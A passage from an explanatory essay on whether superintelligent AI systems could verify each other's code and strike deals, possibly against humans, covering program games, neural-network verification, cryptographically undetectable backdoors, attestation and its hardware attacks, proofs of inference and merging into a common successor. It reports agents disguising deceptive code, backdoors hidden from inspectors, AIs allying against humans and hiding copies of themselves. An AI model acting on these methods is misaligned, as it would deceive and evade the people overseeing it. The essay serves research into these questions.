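Access to code did not by itself lead to cooperation in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments. They gave Kimi K2 one of three instructions: maximise your score, do so as cooperatively as possible, or do so by deception where it helps. They then used the average scores to calculate which type of agent would spread over time in a mixed population. In the Coin Game, the purely self-interested type took over from every starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperators was stable, but so was a population of deceivers.

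The deceptive agents tried to mislead readers. One planned to write a program that simulated its opponent's next move, and to disguise it with harmless function names and comments calling it a slightly improved greedy rule. But on average, the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents.

In a separate test, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs. The two programs in each pair came from separate requests, with no shared text arranged in advance, and they cooperated in 85.5 per cent of their moves. Two CliqueBots with different texts would cooperate much less often. However, the instructions also suggested starting with cooperation and falling back on Tit for Tat, which would produce a lot of cooperation even if the programs made no use of each other's code.

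All of these players read short programs, which are much easier to read than the systems that wrote them. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains why a neural network can't easily take another network's weights as input. It would need room for millions or billions of numbers, and if the other network had to read it in return, each would have to keep growing to take in the other. The numbers also have no fixed meaning, because rearranging a network's units along with their connections changes the list of weights but not the network's behaviour.

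Lin and colleagues avoided the problem by having o4-mini write each player's strategy as code in response to the other's. The players quickly found the best outcome in three simple coordination games, but their results were unstable in a harder task where they had to collect food together on a grid. The players had no reason to deceive each other, because they shared the rewards. Superintelligences could do the same only if each knew that the other was bound by its short program.

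## Can anyone tell from a neural network's weights what it will do?

The theorems about program games concern programs of a few lines, but a superintelligence built like today's AI systems would be a learned network with billions of weights. Two such systems that exchanged weights might be like two people who exchange brain scans. Each would have an accurate record of the other but still not know whether the other would keep a promise. Joey Marcellino raised a similar objection in a short post on the forum LessWrong, responding to claims that superintelligences will cooperate by proving things about each other's source code. Marcellino wrote that if the code is a neural network, it is not at all clear that a realistic amount of computing would be enough to solve the problem.

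### What Rice's theorem rules out

The best-known limit on predicting programs is a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. He proved that if some programs have a behavioural property, such as cooperating with DupocBot, and others lack it, no method can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

The proof uses Alan Turing's earlier result that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose an inspector could always tell whether a program cooperates. Take any program M, and write a new program that first runs M, ignores the result and then cooperates. The new program cooperates exactly when M stops, so the inspector could tell whether any program stops, which contradicts Turing's result.

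This rules out only a method that works for every program. People can still prove what a particular program will do, as Duclaux and colleagues did for most pairings in their library. A method can also work for many programs if it is allowed to give no answer for others. DupocBot works this way and defects whenever its search for a proof fails. A designer who wants others to be able to check a program can write one whose behaviour is easy to prove.

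The theorem doesn't apply to a single pass through an ordinary neural network, because the network always finishes after a fixed number of steps and has a finite number of possible inputs. An inspector could in principle try every input, but this would take too much computing. For an image classifier that takes in 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values, the number of possible inputs is more than 362,000 digits long.

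### Proofs about neural networks

In formal verification, an inspector specifies a range of inputs and a condition that the network's outputs should meet. A program called a verifier then tries either to prove, without testing each input, that the condition holds for every input in the range, or to find an input that breaks it.

Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which pass on their input if it is positive and output zero otherwise. Once a verifier has determined which units output zero, the rest is simple arithmetic. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good verifiers rule out most of these without checking each one, but Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the general problem is NP-complete. A verifier that was fast on every network could also be used to solve thousands of other problems quickly, and most experts believe no such method exists.

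*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a test that shows why networks are hard to verify, using small networks that encode logic puzzles. Each puzzle has up to 100 true-or-false statements and a list of conditions such as "statement 3 is true, or statement 8 is false, or statement 20 is true". Solving a puzzle means determining whether all the conditions can hold at once. The network has one input from 0 to 1 for each statement. Its first output reaches 1 if the conditions hold, and its second output is positive if any input is strictly between 0 and 1. To prove that the first output can't reach 1 while the second stays at zero, a verifier has to prove that the conditions can't all hold at once. So the network is as hard to verify as the puzzle is to solve, even though it has only one hidden layer of at most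 700 units.

Networks trained for practical purposes are often easier to check. In 2017, researchers studied 45 networks of 300 units each that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Their checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed just under two minutes for each.

The largest network whose size Ladner and colleagues give classifies photographs and has 138 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The task is to show that small changes to a photograph's pixels cannot change the label the network gives it. The competition also included two vision transformers, which have the same basic design as language models, but the team that proposed them had cut them to two and three layers to make verification possible. Even for image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, the tool that won the competition had left about 5 per cent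 of 60,000 questions unanswered after spending 1,000 seconds on each.

A proof can also be wrong about what a network will do. Verifiers usually assume exact arithmetic, but a running network rounds its numbers, so its output can differ from what was proved for inputs very close to a boundary. Verifiers also have bugs. In the competition, one early-stage tool gave 955 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winning tool gave one such answer.

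For a deal between superintelligences, the kind of property to be proved matters more than the size of the network. The competition's properties are statements about numbers, such as "if every pixel stays within these limits, this output will be the largest". To prove "this system will keep the treaty", an inspector would first have to define treaty-keeping in terms of the network's input and output numbers, for every situation the system might meet. The competition comes closest to language with two networks of 128 hidden units, one of which recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. A separate language model first turns the user's sentence into numbers, and the proof doesn't cover that step.

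Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues write in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) that existing verification techniques do not readily apply to large language models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that verifying individual properties will become feasible even for models with billions of parameters.

Nazeri and colleagues calculate a minimum probability that a model will give a harmful reply to one fixed prompt. They follow the replies it might give, piece by piece, and add up the probabilities of the harmful ones they find. The total is a minimum because any harmful replies they missed would add to it. A treaty partner needs to know instead that the probability of betrayal is no higher than some limit. The standard way to find such a limit is sampling. If a model betrays nobody in 1,000 independent trials, the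 usual formula gives 99 per cent confidence that it would do so less than about 0.5 per cent of the time. After a million such trials, the limit is about 1 in 190,000. But these limits hold only if the real deal looks exactly like the trials to the model.

### Backdoors that an inspector cannot find

A network's developer may also try to deceive the inspector by planting a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that makes the network behave differently when it receives a secret signal. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a network that approves or refuses loans. The network passes every accuracy test, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last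 digits of the amount, so that the network approves it.

One of their methods works on any network and uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with a public key. The company adds a check to the network that treats one part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the network's decision. An inspector who can only submit applications has no realistic chance of finding a valid signature, and so can't distinguish this network from one without the check. The method assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

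An inspector who can see the weights might notice the signature check but still couldn't tell which inputs trigger it. Even a superintelligence that read every weight could learn only that there was a password, whereas in Soares's thought experiment it could find the password by reading the AI's mind.

Goldwasser and colleagues also hid backdoors from inspectors who have all the weights and the training data, but only in two types of network with a single hidden layer. The company runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data, and cheats only by hiding a faint pattern, which depends on a secret, in the first layer's random numbers. With the secret, the company can reverse the network's answer to any input by changing the input slightly.

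| What the inspector can do | Networks covered | What the inspector would have to solve |
|---|---|---|
| Submit inputs and see outputs | any | forging a digital signature |
| Read all the weights | one hidden layer of cosine units with random weights | lattice problems, which also protect new encryption standards |
| Read all the weights | one hidden layer of ReLUs with random weights | sparse PCA, which means finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many measurements |

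These last two types of network are far simpler than a modern AI system. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), the 2022 results left open whether anyone could hide a backdoor in general models from an inspector who sees the weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes a later method that works for any network, including language models, but the method relies on a way of scrambling programs that is still impractical.

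*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) gives a stronger result for a class of networks with many layers. The first layer must be a fixed table of random numbers that compresses the input, and the later layers must roughly preserve distances. The trainer can choose the first layer so that adding a secret pattern to any input hardly changes the output. In a small test of a first layer that turned 100 numbers into 10, the planted pattern changed the output by about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best pattern that three search methods found changed it by 0.03.

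If the first layer compresses its input strongly enough, tampering barely changes the probability of any given set of weights, so even an inspector with unlimited computing power could not reliably tell honest weights from tampered ones. Such an inspector could find the kind of pattern a tamperer plants by trying every possibility, but honest networks contain such patterns too. Cryptography is needed only to ensure that nobody with realistic computing power can find one without having planted it.

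Whether a defender can uncover a backdoor also depends on how it was planted. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studied attackers who can influence a network only through the labels on its training examples. If training on labelled examples teaches the network a secret rule, a defender with as many examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and recover the rule. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction. However, the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which may be hard to get. The result also doesn't cover attackers who write the weights directly or choose the random numbers used in training, and a superintelligence that prepared its own weights for inspection could do both.

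### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A suspicious partner might train the network a little further to try to disrupt anything hidden in it. This may not work, because the 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues shows how to rebuild any network so that the standard training method leaves it unchanged.

A more promising approach is to remove the effects of tampering whether or not anyone can detect it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds and subtracts numbers, with totals that wrap round as on a clock. The program gives wrong answers for 15 per cent of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and has the program add u to x, subtract u from y, and add the two results. The u's cancel out, so the total should be x + y. Each of the three steps uses random-looking numbers, so an attacker gains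 nothing by corrupting the program's answer for x and y. The chance that at least one step goes wrong is at most 45 per cent. If the user repeats the process with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, it will almost certainly be right.

The trick works because addition's simple structure lets the user replace one question with several random ones. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved similar results for tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial formula, and for some others, such as those a shallow decision tree can solve. Nobody knows how to break up "Should I keep this treaty today?" this way. So the method gives little help with a negotiating partner, though it could protect simpler tools that the partner supplies.

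### How much researchers can explain today

Most networks probably contain no cryptographic backdoor, but researchers still can't explain most of what these networks do. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warns that the gap could widen as models grow. When Anthropic released tools for studying language models in 2025, it wrote that understanding of AI's inner workings lagged far behind what AI could do.

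By a strict standard, people fully understand only tiny networks. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC tests its understanding of a network by calculating from the weights how often the network will be right, without running it on examples. For a network with 10 parameters, the calculation gave an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

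The largest network that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. Another, with 432 parameters, finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy. ARC worked out what 5 of that network's 16 internal units do. One, for example, tracks the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent. Most of the other 11 have too many connections for the same approach to work, and ARC could not use what it knew to estimate the network's accuracy well.

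Researchers have had more success explaining single behaviours in larger models. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reviews work on circuits, the groups of connected parts that produce a particular behaviour. One well-known circuit in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Some parts detect that "John" appears twice, others suppress it, and others copy the remaining name. The review describes a substantial gap between explaining this and explaining planning or deception in the most advanced systems. Tools that trace circuits in large commercial models have captured only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts.

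A treaty partner would need to explain only the parts of a network that determine whether it complies with the treaty, but the partner would have to know that it had found all of them. An explanation that covers 99 per cent of the network's computation could still miss a small mechanism that makes the network defect.

### Where a superintelligence would have the advantage

Much interpretability work is slow human labour, and AI systems are starting to take it over. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), Khan, Kohli and colleagues gave language models 84 partly artificial circuits and asked what each part does. The models formed guesses and tested them by intervening in the circuit. Their explanations were useful, but no model was best throughout, and the models did not have to locate the circuits themselves. A superintelligence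 would presumably do far better. No theorem rules out its understanding an ordinary network that no human can understand, and this is the strongest reason to think superintelligences could read each other when humans could not read them.

Greater ability helps much less against the mathematical limits. Rice's theorem applies equally to everyone, but it matters little because each party has to judge only one particular partner. Worst-case verification is a more serious problem. If each extra unit doubles the work, a billion times as much computing power lets an inspector verify a network with only about 30 more units. An inspector with better ideas could still succeed on many networks, but not on one that an equally clever opponent had designed to be hard to verify.

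The cryptographic limits also apply to a superintelligence unless it can break the assumptions behind them. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, so it might be able to. In that case, other superintelligences might detect backdoors that rely on those assumptions while humans could not, which is the situation Soares describes. If the assumptions hold, an AI that uses cryptography to hide its intentions from humans also hides them from other superintelligences.

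One reply to Marcellino was that superintelligences deep into an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, may not be neural networks at all. They might also keep the networks but make them easier to inspect. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes a way to train a language model so that a smaller circuit produces a given behaviour. The method repeatedly cuts the connections that matter least and retrains a small added component to reproduce the original behaviour using the remaining connections. The resulting circuits are small enough for researchers to test every combination of their parts. The new model's predictions differ somewhat from the original's, so an inspector would have to check that the partner was running the new one. Superintelligences that couldn't make themselves readable might build a new system that all of them could check.

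The AI systems may also need only probable knowledge of what each other will do, because a deal can be worth keeping even if the other side sometimes misjudges who will keep it. But an inspector must be able to tell an honest system from the best-disguised defector a superintelligence could build. A perfectly hidden backdoor would make this impossible, however well the inspector judged ordinary systems.

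The superintelligences' advantage therefore depends on whether the system they are inspecting wants to be understood. If it does, they can probably understand designs that are much too complicated for people. But a system that wants to deceive them has a superintelligence's skill at hiding, so they may do no better against it than humans do against a weaker AI. A system that wants to be trusted could also supply a proof of its own behaviour. Finding such a proof might take a superintelligence, but humans as well as AIs could check it with a short, simple program.

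## Could AI systems prove which code they run, or build a successor they all trust?

A proof about a program is useful to a partner only if that program is the one that will act. A superintelligence could hand over a harmless program with a correct proof of good behaviour, then run a different one. It could run the harmless program but keep a copy of itself working elsewhere, not bound by any promise. Or it could run the program honestly until the partner has committed itself, and then replace it. Understanding the code perfectly wouldn't protect the partner against any of these. Superintelligences would need a substitute for the shared computer in Tennenholtz's model.

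### The Hotz–Yudkowsky debate

In an online debate in August 2023, the programmer and hacker George Hotz and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether superintelligences could reach mutual cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The next day, in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (geohot, 2023), Hotz wrote that he was "99% sure this is impossible" for two complex systems acting in the real world under time limits. He expected AI systems to remain inscrutable collections of weights, and could not see how practical agents would prove to each other that they would cooperate. He also objected to the premise that the players read each other's source code, because his source code is the last thing he would show someone he was negotiating with.

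In online discussions of the debate, people objected that AI systems would lie about their code, a point Hotz's post does not make. One commenter, who thought Hotz would probably agree, imagined ten superintelligences that unite against humans and promise never to betray each other. Nine of them then turn on the tenth, whose goals differ most from theirs, and make the same promise again, and the pattern repeats. The commenter argued that sharing code would not stop this, because a system can claim to be GPT-5 and correctly answer every question about GPT-5's weights even if it is a different system that only has a copy of them.

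The same commenter thought hardware could solve the problem if it reported a fingerprint of the system's weights and the system could not alter that fingerprint. But humans or some other third party would have to supply that hardware.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Many server processors and AI chips already have a feature of this kind, called a trusted execution environment, which is a protected part of the machine that even the machine's own operating system cannot read or change. The following description of attestation combines the accounts in *πCreds* (2026) and Asad and Grunseid's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

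1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip.
2. When a program loads, the chip computes a measurement of it, a short fingerprint that would be different if the program were different.
3. The chip signs the measurement with its key.
4. The partner checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip, and that the measurement matches the program it has examined.

This slows the systems down very little. Asad and Grunseid, who work for a company in this business, found that well-configured language models ran about 1 to 3 per cent slower on NVIDIA's B200 chips, and training on eight chips ran 10 to 13 per cent slower. On the older H100 chips, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a slowdown of 4 to 8 per cent for running models.

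A valid attestation rules out only the first kind of fraud, in which the machine runs a different program. It doesn't reveal copies on other machines. The partner can ask for a new attestation every minute, but the owner can still switch the program off after the last one. Attestation alone therefore doesn't bind anyone, but it could if only the attested program held the keys to something valuable, because the owner would lose what the keys control by switching it off.

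The partner also has to trust the manufacturer. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that nothing in the design prevents a manufacturer and a spy agency from together producing valid attestations for a fake environment. The partner has to trust whoever has physical custody of the machine too, because the chips' designers set out to stop software attacks and accepted weaker protection against physical ones in return for speed.

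Researchers exploited that weakness in 2025 by inserting a device between a computer's memory and its sockets. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a major root cause is that these chips always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way, so an observer can spot repetitions. A fix would require changes to the processor, and the paper considers it unrealistic to wait for one as of 2026. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes one of these attacks, which took less than 45 minutes with equipment costing under $1,000 and gave the researchers a signing key they could use to forge attestations. They advised networks not to let arbitrary parties join as trusted members. In another of these attacks, on newer chips, researchers ran work on an unprotected graphics processor and still passed NVIDIA's attestation. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*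 (2026) reports extracting the root secret of an older AMD processor with software alone, without physical access.

Superintelligences that own their data centres are close to the worst case for this technology, because the AI being checked has unlimited access to the machine that produces the evidence about its code. Each could instead run its program in the other's data centre, but the other could then tamper with the program.

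Another participant in the discussion suggested a method that needs no manufacturer's key. Alice writes a puzzle that takes 10 seconds on Carol's type of chip and at least 20 seconds on any known machine imitating it. If the answer arrives in 10.5 seconds, Carol ran the puzzle on the real chip, unless she has secretly built a faster imitation. If Carol is a superintelligence, such a secret advance in chip design is a serious possibility.

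### Proofs that a particular model produced an output

Cryptographic proofs of inference can show which model produced an output without relying on trusted hardware. The model's owner first publishes a commitment, a short string that binds the owner to specific weights. With each output, the owner supplies a proof that those weights produce that output from the given input. The partner can check the proof without having the weights.

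These proofs used to be very slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters using zkLLM, a system from 2024. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved a run of a model with about 32 billion parameters on 4,096 tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes. Producing the proof took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor and cost 6.4 cents. Checking it took 19 seconds on one core of an ordinary processor.

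Sable works on a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, and this version's first choice for the next token matches the original's only 86.3 per cent of the time. Two superintelligences could avoid this mismatch by making their whole-number versions the parties to the deal. The proofs also leak information, and about 20,000 of them are enough to reveal secret weights.

Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg describes as concurrent work, keeps the weights hidden. It handles a model with 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion, at about 111 tokens a second. One commitment can be used for at most 688,127 batches of proofs before its secrecy runs out. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design without this limit.

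In a much faster method from *Towards Verifiable AI*, the owner commits to every intermediate value in the network, which takes about 6 milliseconds, and the partner then checks a randomly chosen path through the network. Allen and colleagues explain that this check can catch an owner who has substituted a different model, but that securing it against an owner who fabricates the whole record is still a research problem. That problem matters here because a superintelligence planning a betrayal would fabricate the whole record.

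Proofs of inference let a partner reject any message or order that comes without one, but they do not show that the other party has done nothing else. Rejecting messages without proofs would not stop an attack launched from an undeclared computer.

A system that proved all its work would also have only about 2 per cent of its computing power left for the work itself, because a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation it covers. If the partner demanded proofs for a random one in 1,000 outputs, proving would add only about 5 per cent to the computation, but a single dishonest output would go undetected 999 times out of 1,000. That may be acceptable in a long series of small trades, but it is no use in a deal that one betrayal can end.

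### The cost of disclosure

Even if the systems could prove which code they run, Hotz's reluctance to show it would still make sense, because code can reveal its owner's weaknesses and the worst terms the owner would accept. Zhu and colleagues also warn that commitments that require agents to reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example where secrecy leads to a war both sides would rather avoid. Country 1 proposes a division of some territory, and country 2 accepts it or fights. Only country 2 knows whether its army is weak or strong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that war would do each side damage worth a tenth of the territory's value, and that country 2 would win with probability 0.2 if weak and 0.6 if strong. A weak country 2 will then accept a share of 0.1, while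 a strong one will insist on 0.5.

If country 1 offers 0.5, it keeps 0.5 for certain. If it offers 0.1, it keeps 0.9 when country 2 is weak, but when country 2 is strong, country 1 has to fight and can expect only 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The low offer is therefore better for country 1 if country 2 has more than a one-in-three chance of being weak. If country 1 makes that offer and country 2 is strong, they fight and country 2 can expect 0.5. Both would have done better if country 1 had taken 0.4 and country 2 had taken 0.6 without fighting.

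Country 2 could let inspectors in to see how strong its army is, but they would also learn which of two sites is its weak point. Country 1 will not attack either site while it has to guess, because it would lose more by guessing wrong than it would gain by guessing right. If it knew which site was weak, it would attack, so country 2 keeps the inspectors out.

DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. Each player submits a device that examines the other players' devices before revealing anything. Country 2's device admits the inspectors only if country 1's device is bound to accept the agreed division and not exploit the weak point. If one player submits a different device, the others reveal nothing to that player and punish it. With such devices, any achievable outcome can be an equilibrium as long as each player's expected payoff is at least the lowest the others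 could hold it to while keeping their secrets. The theorem assumes that nobody can disclose false information.

The devices in the theorem have to match exactly, like copies of CliqueBot, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also designed a more flexible program based on GroundedFairBot. If 1 per cent of the time this program cooperates without checking, a cheat can gain at most about 2 per cent of the largest payoff in the game.

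DiGiovanni and Clifton discuss two obstacles that real programs would face. An agent must demonstrate that the code it shared governs its behaviour, and other agents may find its secrets in the code before its program has agreed to disclose them. One remedy is to keep the secrets in a separate module. Another is a sealed box in which each agent places a copy of itself. The copies can read each other completely but can't act outside the box, and they report back only what the agents' programs decided to do and disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything that another agent's program refused to disclose, the box deletes everything inside it.

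The agents don't need a mediator, but they all have to trust the box, which brings back the problem of attestation. Each agent also has to trust that the others put true copies of themselves inside.

A participant in the discussion of the Hotz debate proposed that each party submit a simpler program to negotiate for it. Each program would be easy to read and would faithfully pursue its party's aims, and the programs would bargain in an arena that reveals only their verdict. The parties themselves would not have to be readable, so even humans could use this method. A critic replied that a superintelligence could leave its real plans out of the program, collect the concessions and defect later. The proposer answered that whether the parties would respect the verdict was a separate question.

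### Building a common successor

A negotiator needs resources to enforce its verdict, and it would have them if it owned everything the parties used to own. In *trade or merge?*, a mailing list post, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) compared AI systems to companies, which can cooperate by trading or merging. Trade involves the costs of bargaining and enforcing contracts. A merger avoids some of these costs, but the merged company must keep making sure that its managers and staff act in its interest.

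AI systems could avoid that lasting burden by merging. They would build a new AI to maximise a weighted average of their objectives, then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. They would have to verify only the new AI, and only while they were building it. Dai thought this much easier than establishing what code an existing AI is running, and suggested that any society of AI systems might merge into one on its own.

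Merging avoids much of the difficulty of proving which code a system runs and of revealing that code. The builders can watch the new system from the start, so none of its history is hidden from them. They also don't have to show each other their own code, because nobody relies on their behaviour once they have given up their power.

Ruthenis expects superintelligences to build a successor of this kind. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, add that the two builders could hand over power a little at a time until the new system can carry out the deal itself. They compare this loosely to rulers who seal an alliance by marrying and having a child, though a child is a much slower and less reliable delegate. In their view, this avoids the Prisoner's Dilemma rather than solving it.

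Instalments help because the successor can become strong enough to enforce the agreement before the parties have handed over everything. Suppose that power is proportional to resources, and that n equally powerful parties each hand over a share f of theirs. The successor then has nf and each party has 1 − f left, so the successor is stronger than any single party once f is more than 1/(n + 1). With two parties, that threshold is a third of each party's resources. With twenty, it is less than 5 per cent. Before the threshold, a party that stops contributing gains only about one instalment, because the others stop too. After it, the successor can act as the outside enforcer the parties lacked and take what a lone defector owes by force. To be stronger than all the parties combined, it needs more than half of the total resources.

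The AI systems building a shared successor might sabotage the work, since each would gain if the successor secretly favoured it. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* acknowledges this, and answers that even humans sometimes manage joint projects such as international treaties. It also suggests that cryptography might let the builders approve the successor only if it has the values they agreed on. But a cryptographic check needs a precise statement of what to verify, and nobody yet knows how to state "has these values" precisely enough.

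Builders could more easily prove that they followed an agreed training procedure. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) develops proofs of training for language models and tests them on models with up to 13 billion parameters. At that size, proving one 512-token challenge took about 131 seconds, not counting the commitment to the weights. Allen and colleagues consider training substantially harder to prove than inference, because it is a long process that often uses random numbers. Whoever chose those numbers might use them to plant a backdoor, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' simple networks. The builders could prevent this by combining random numbers from every builder, so that no one builder controls the result.

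AI systems building a shared successor would still have to spot any trick in its design or training data. Builders of roughly equal ability might manage that, but a much weaker builder would be in the same position as humans who accept safety tools from an AI cleverer than they are.

Dai also considered minds that can't merge but can rewrite themselves to share a common goal. A trusted third party could check that they had done so. But as such groups combined, eventually only two would be left, and Dai asked who would then act as the third party.

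A builder could also hold back some of what it is supposed to hand over. Power stations and factories are hard to hide, but a system that hands over all its information can keep a copy, including a copy of itself. The successor doesn't need to find every copy if it is strong enough to defeat whatever remains. Whether it is strong enough depends on how much a superintelligence could do with few resources. If one hidden laboratory were enough to build the nanoscale machinery in Yudkowsky's example, a builder that kept a tiny fraction of its resources could be as dangerous as one that kept half.

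The builders must also be able to specify their goals, as Ruthenis assumes they can. Yudkowsky and Soares warn against expecting a theorem prover to establish that an AI is safe. They know of no theorem that anyone could prove about an AI in an unknown environment and that would also mean the AI was good for everyone. Superintelligences would need a comparable theorem about their own goals, or other evidence that satisfied them. They might find either, but the argument for merging assumes they will.

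Even exact goals can combine badly. Suppose the successor values a staple and a paperclip equally, and a coil of wire makes either 30 staples or 20 paperclips. It will make only staples, and the builder that wanted paperclips will get none. The builders can avoid this by dividing the wire instead of adding up the goals, but then they have to agree on the division.

### Which of these tools humans could use

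Humans can use attestation and proofs of inference without superhuman ability, because ordinary computers do the checking. They could be as sure as any AI about which weights a system was running. They still wouldn't know what those weights would do without other evidence about that particular program.

Hardware attestation gives humans some leverage. Humans currently run the chip companies and guard the data centres, so AI systems that used attestation to conspire against humans would have to rely on humans to vouch for them. The systems could make their own chips, but each would then have to trust the factory that made the other's chips.

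Humans would find it harder to join in building a common successor. Ruthenis argues that humans can't write down their own values exactly, and so can't check whether a successor has them. They would still need that check if they handed over power in stages, because a successor that intended to betray them would have reason to behave well until it was stronger than they were. If humans stopped handing over power before then, the successor would be too weak to enforce the deal.

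## Would AI systems that can verify each other agree on a deal against humans?

Two superintelligences that could verify each other perfectly would still have to decide who gets what, because verification makes many different deals possible.

### How many deals can hold

In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) worked out which deals are possible. Their model is a program game in which players can use lawyers or other devices in place of programs, or use no device at all. They proved that in any game with two players and a finite number of actions, a single set of devices can sustain every outcome that meets two conditions. The players must be able to reach it together, by lottery if necessary, and each must get at least the payoff that the other could hold them down to. Repeating a game endlessly allows the same range of outcomes, but here the players meet only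 once. The result extends to more than two players if those who punish a cheat can coordinate.

One of their examples is a fight over a prize worth 10.

| | B fights | B gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **A fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **A gives way** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Without devices, both players fight and get 2, because fighting is better whatever the other does. Tossing a coin to decide who gives way would give each player an average of 5. To make the toss binding, each player submits a device with three parts: the lottery they have agreed on, a random number between 0 and 1, and an instruction to fight if the other device contains a different lottery. If the lotteries match, the devices add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. A wins the prize if the result is below 0.5. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 add up to 1.3, which leaves 0.3, so A wins. Neither player can rig the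 result, because the other's number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

Any lottery that gives A between a 20 and an 80 per cent chance of the prize is also an equilibrium. At 80 per cent, B gets an average of 2, the same as from fighting. The standard Prisoner's Dilemma also has lopsided equilibria. In one of them, both players cooperate a third of the time, and A defects against a cooperating B the rest of the time. A gets an average of about 2.67 and B gets 0. Simulated populations of simple programs settled on full cooperation, but those programs had no way to propose a lottery that favoured one side.

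Kalai and colleagues expect that players who can talk first will probably settle on one of these equilibria, just as two users of CliqueBot can agree on its text.

Talking helps less when each side prefers a different deal. In another of their examples, two parents dispute custody of a child. If only one insists, that parent gets 3 and the one who yields gets 2. If both insist or both yield, each gets nothing. A contract that decides by lottery is worth 2.5 to each, but a parent who expects the other to yield would rather refuse the lottery and insist.

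### Incompatible demands

Superintelligences that can make binding commitments can also commit to conflicting demands. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, imagines two AI systems competing for a resource. Each can create a successor that will always demand 60 per cent of it, but needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may therefore lock in the demand before either discovers that the other has done the same.

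As an invented example, suppose the systems split the resource equally if neither locks in a demand, and a war would leave each with 20 per cent of it.

| | B waits | B locks in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **A locks in 60** | 60, 40 | 20, 20 |

If A is the only one to lock in its demand, B does better to accept 40 than to fight for 20. A doesn't know what B has done, so let q be the probability that B has already locked in 60. A then expects 60 − 40q from locking in and 50 − 10q from waiting. Locking in is better if q is below one third. If both systems lock in a third of the time, neither gains by changing its policy, and they go to war one time in nine. When both have locked in, each can verify with complete confidence that the other will not back down, but it is too late for either to back down itself.

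*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the incentive behind this. An agent that chooses only by expected consequences, ignoring how a situation arose, gives in to credible threats and makes threats when it expects others to give in. Each such agent therefore wants to commit before the others do, like a driver in a game of Chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window first. An agent loses the race if it learns of another's commitment before making its own, regardless of their order in clock time.

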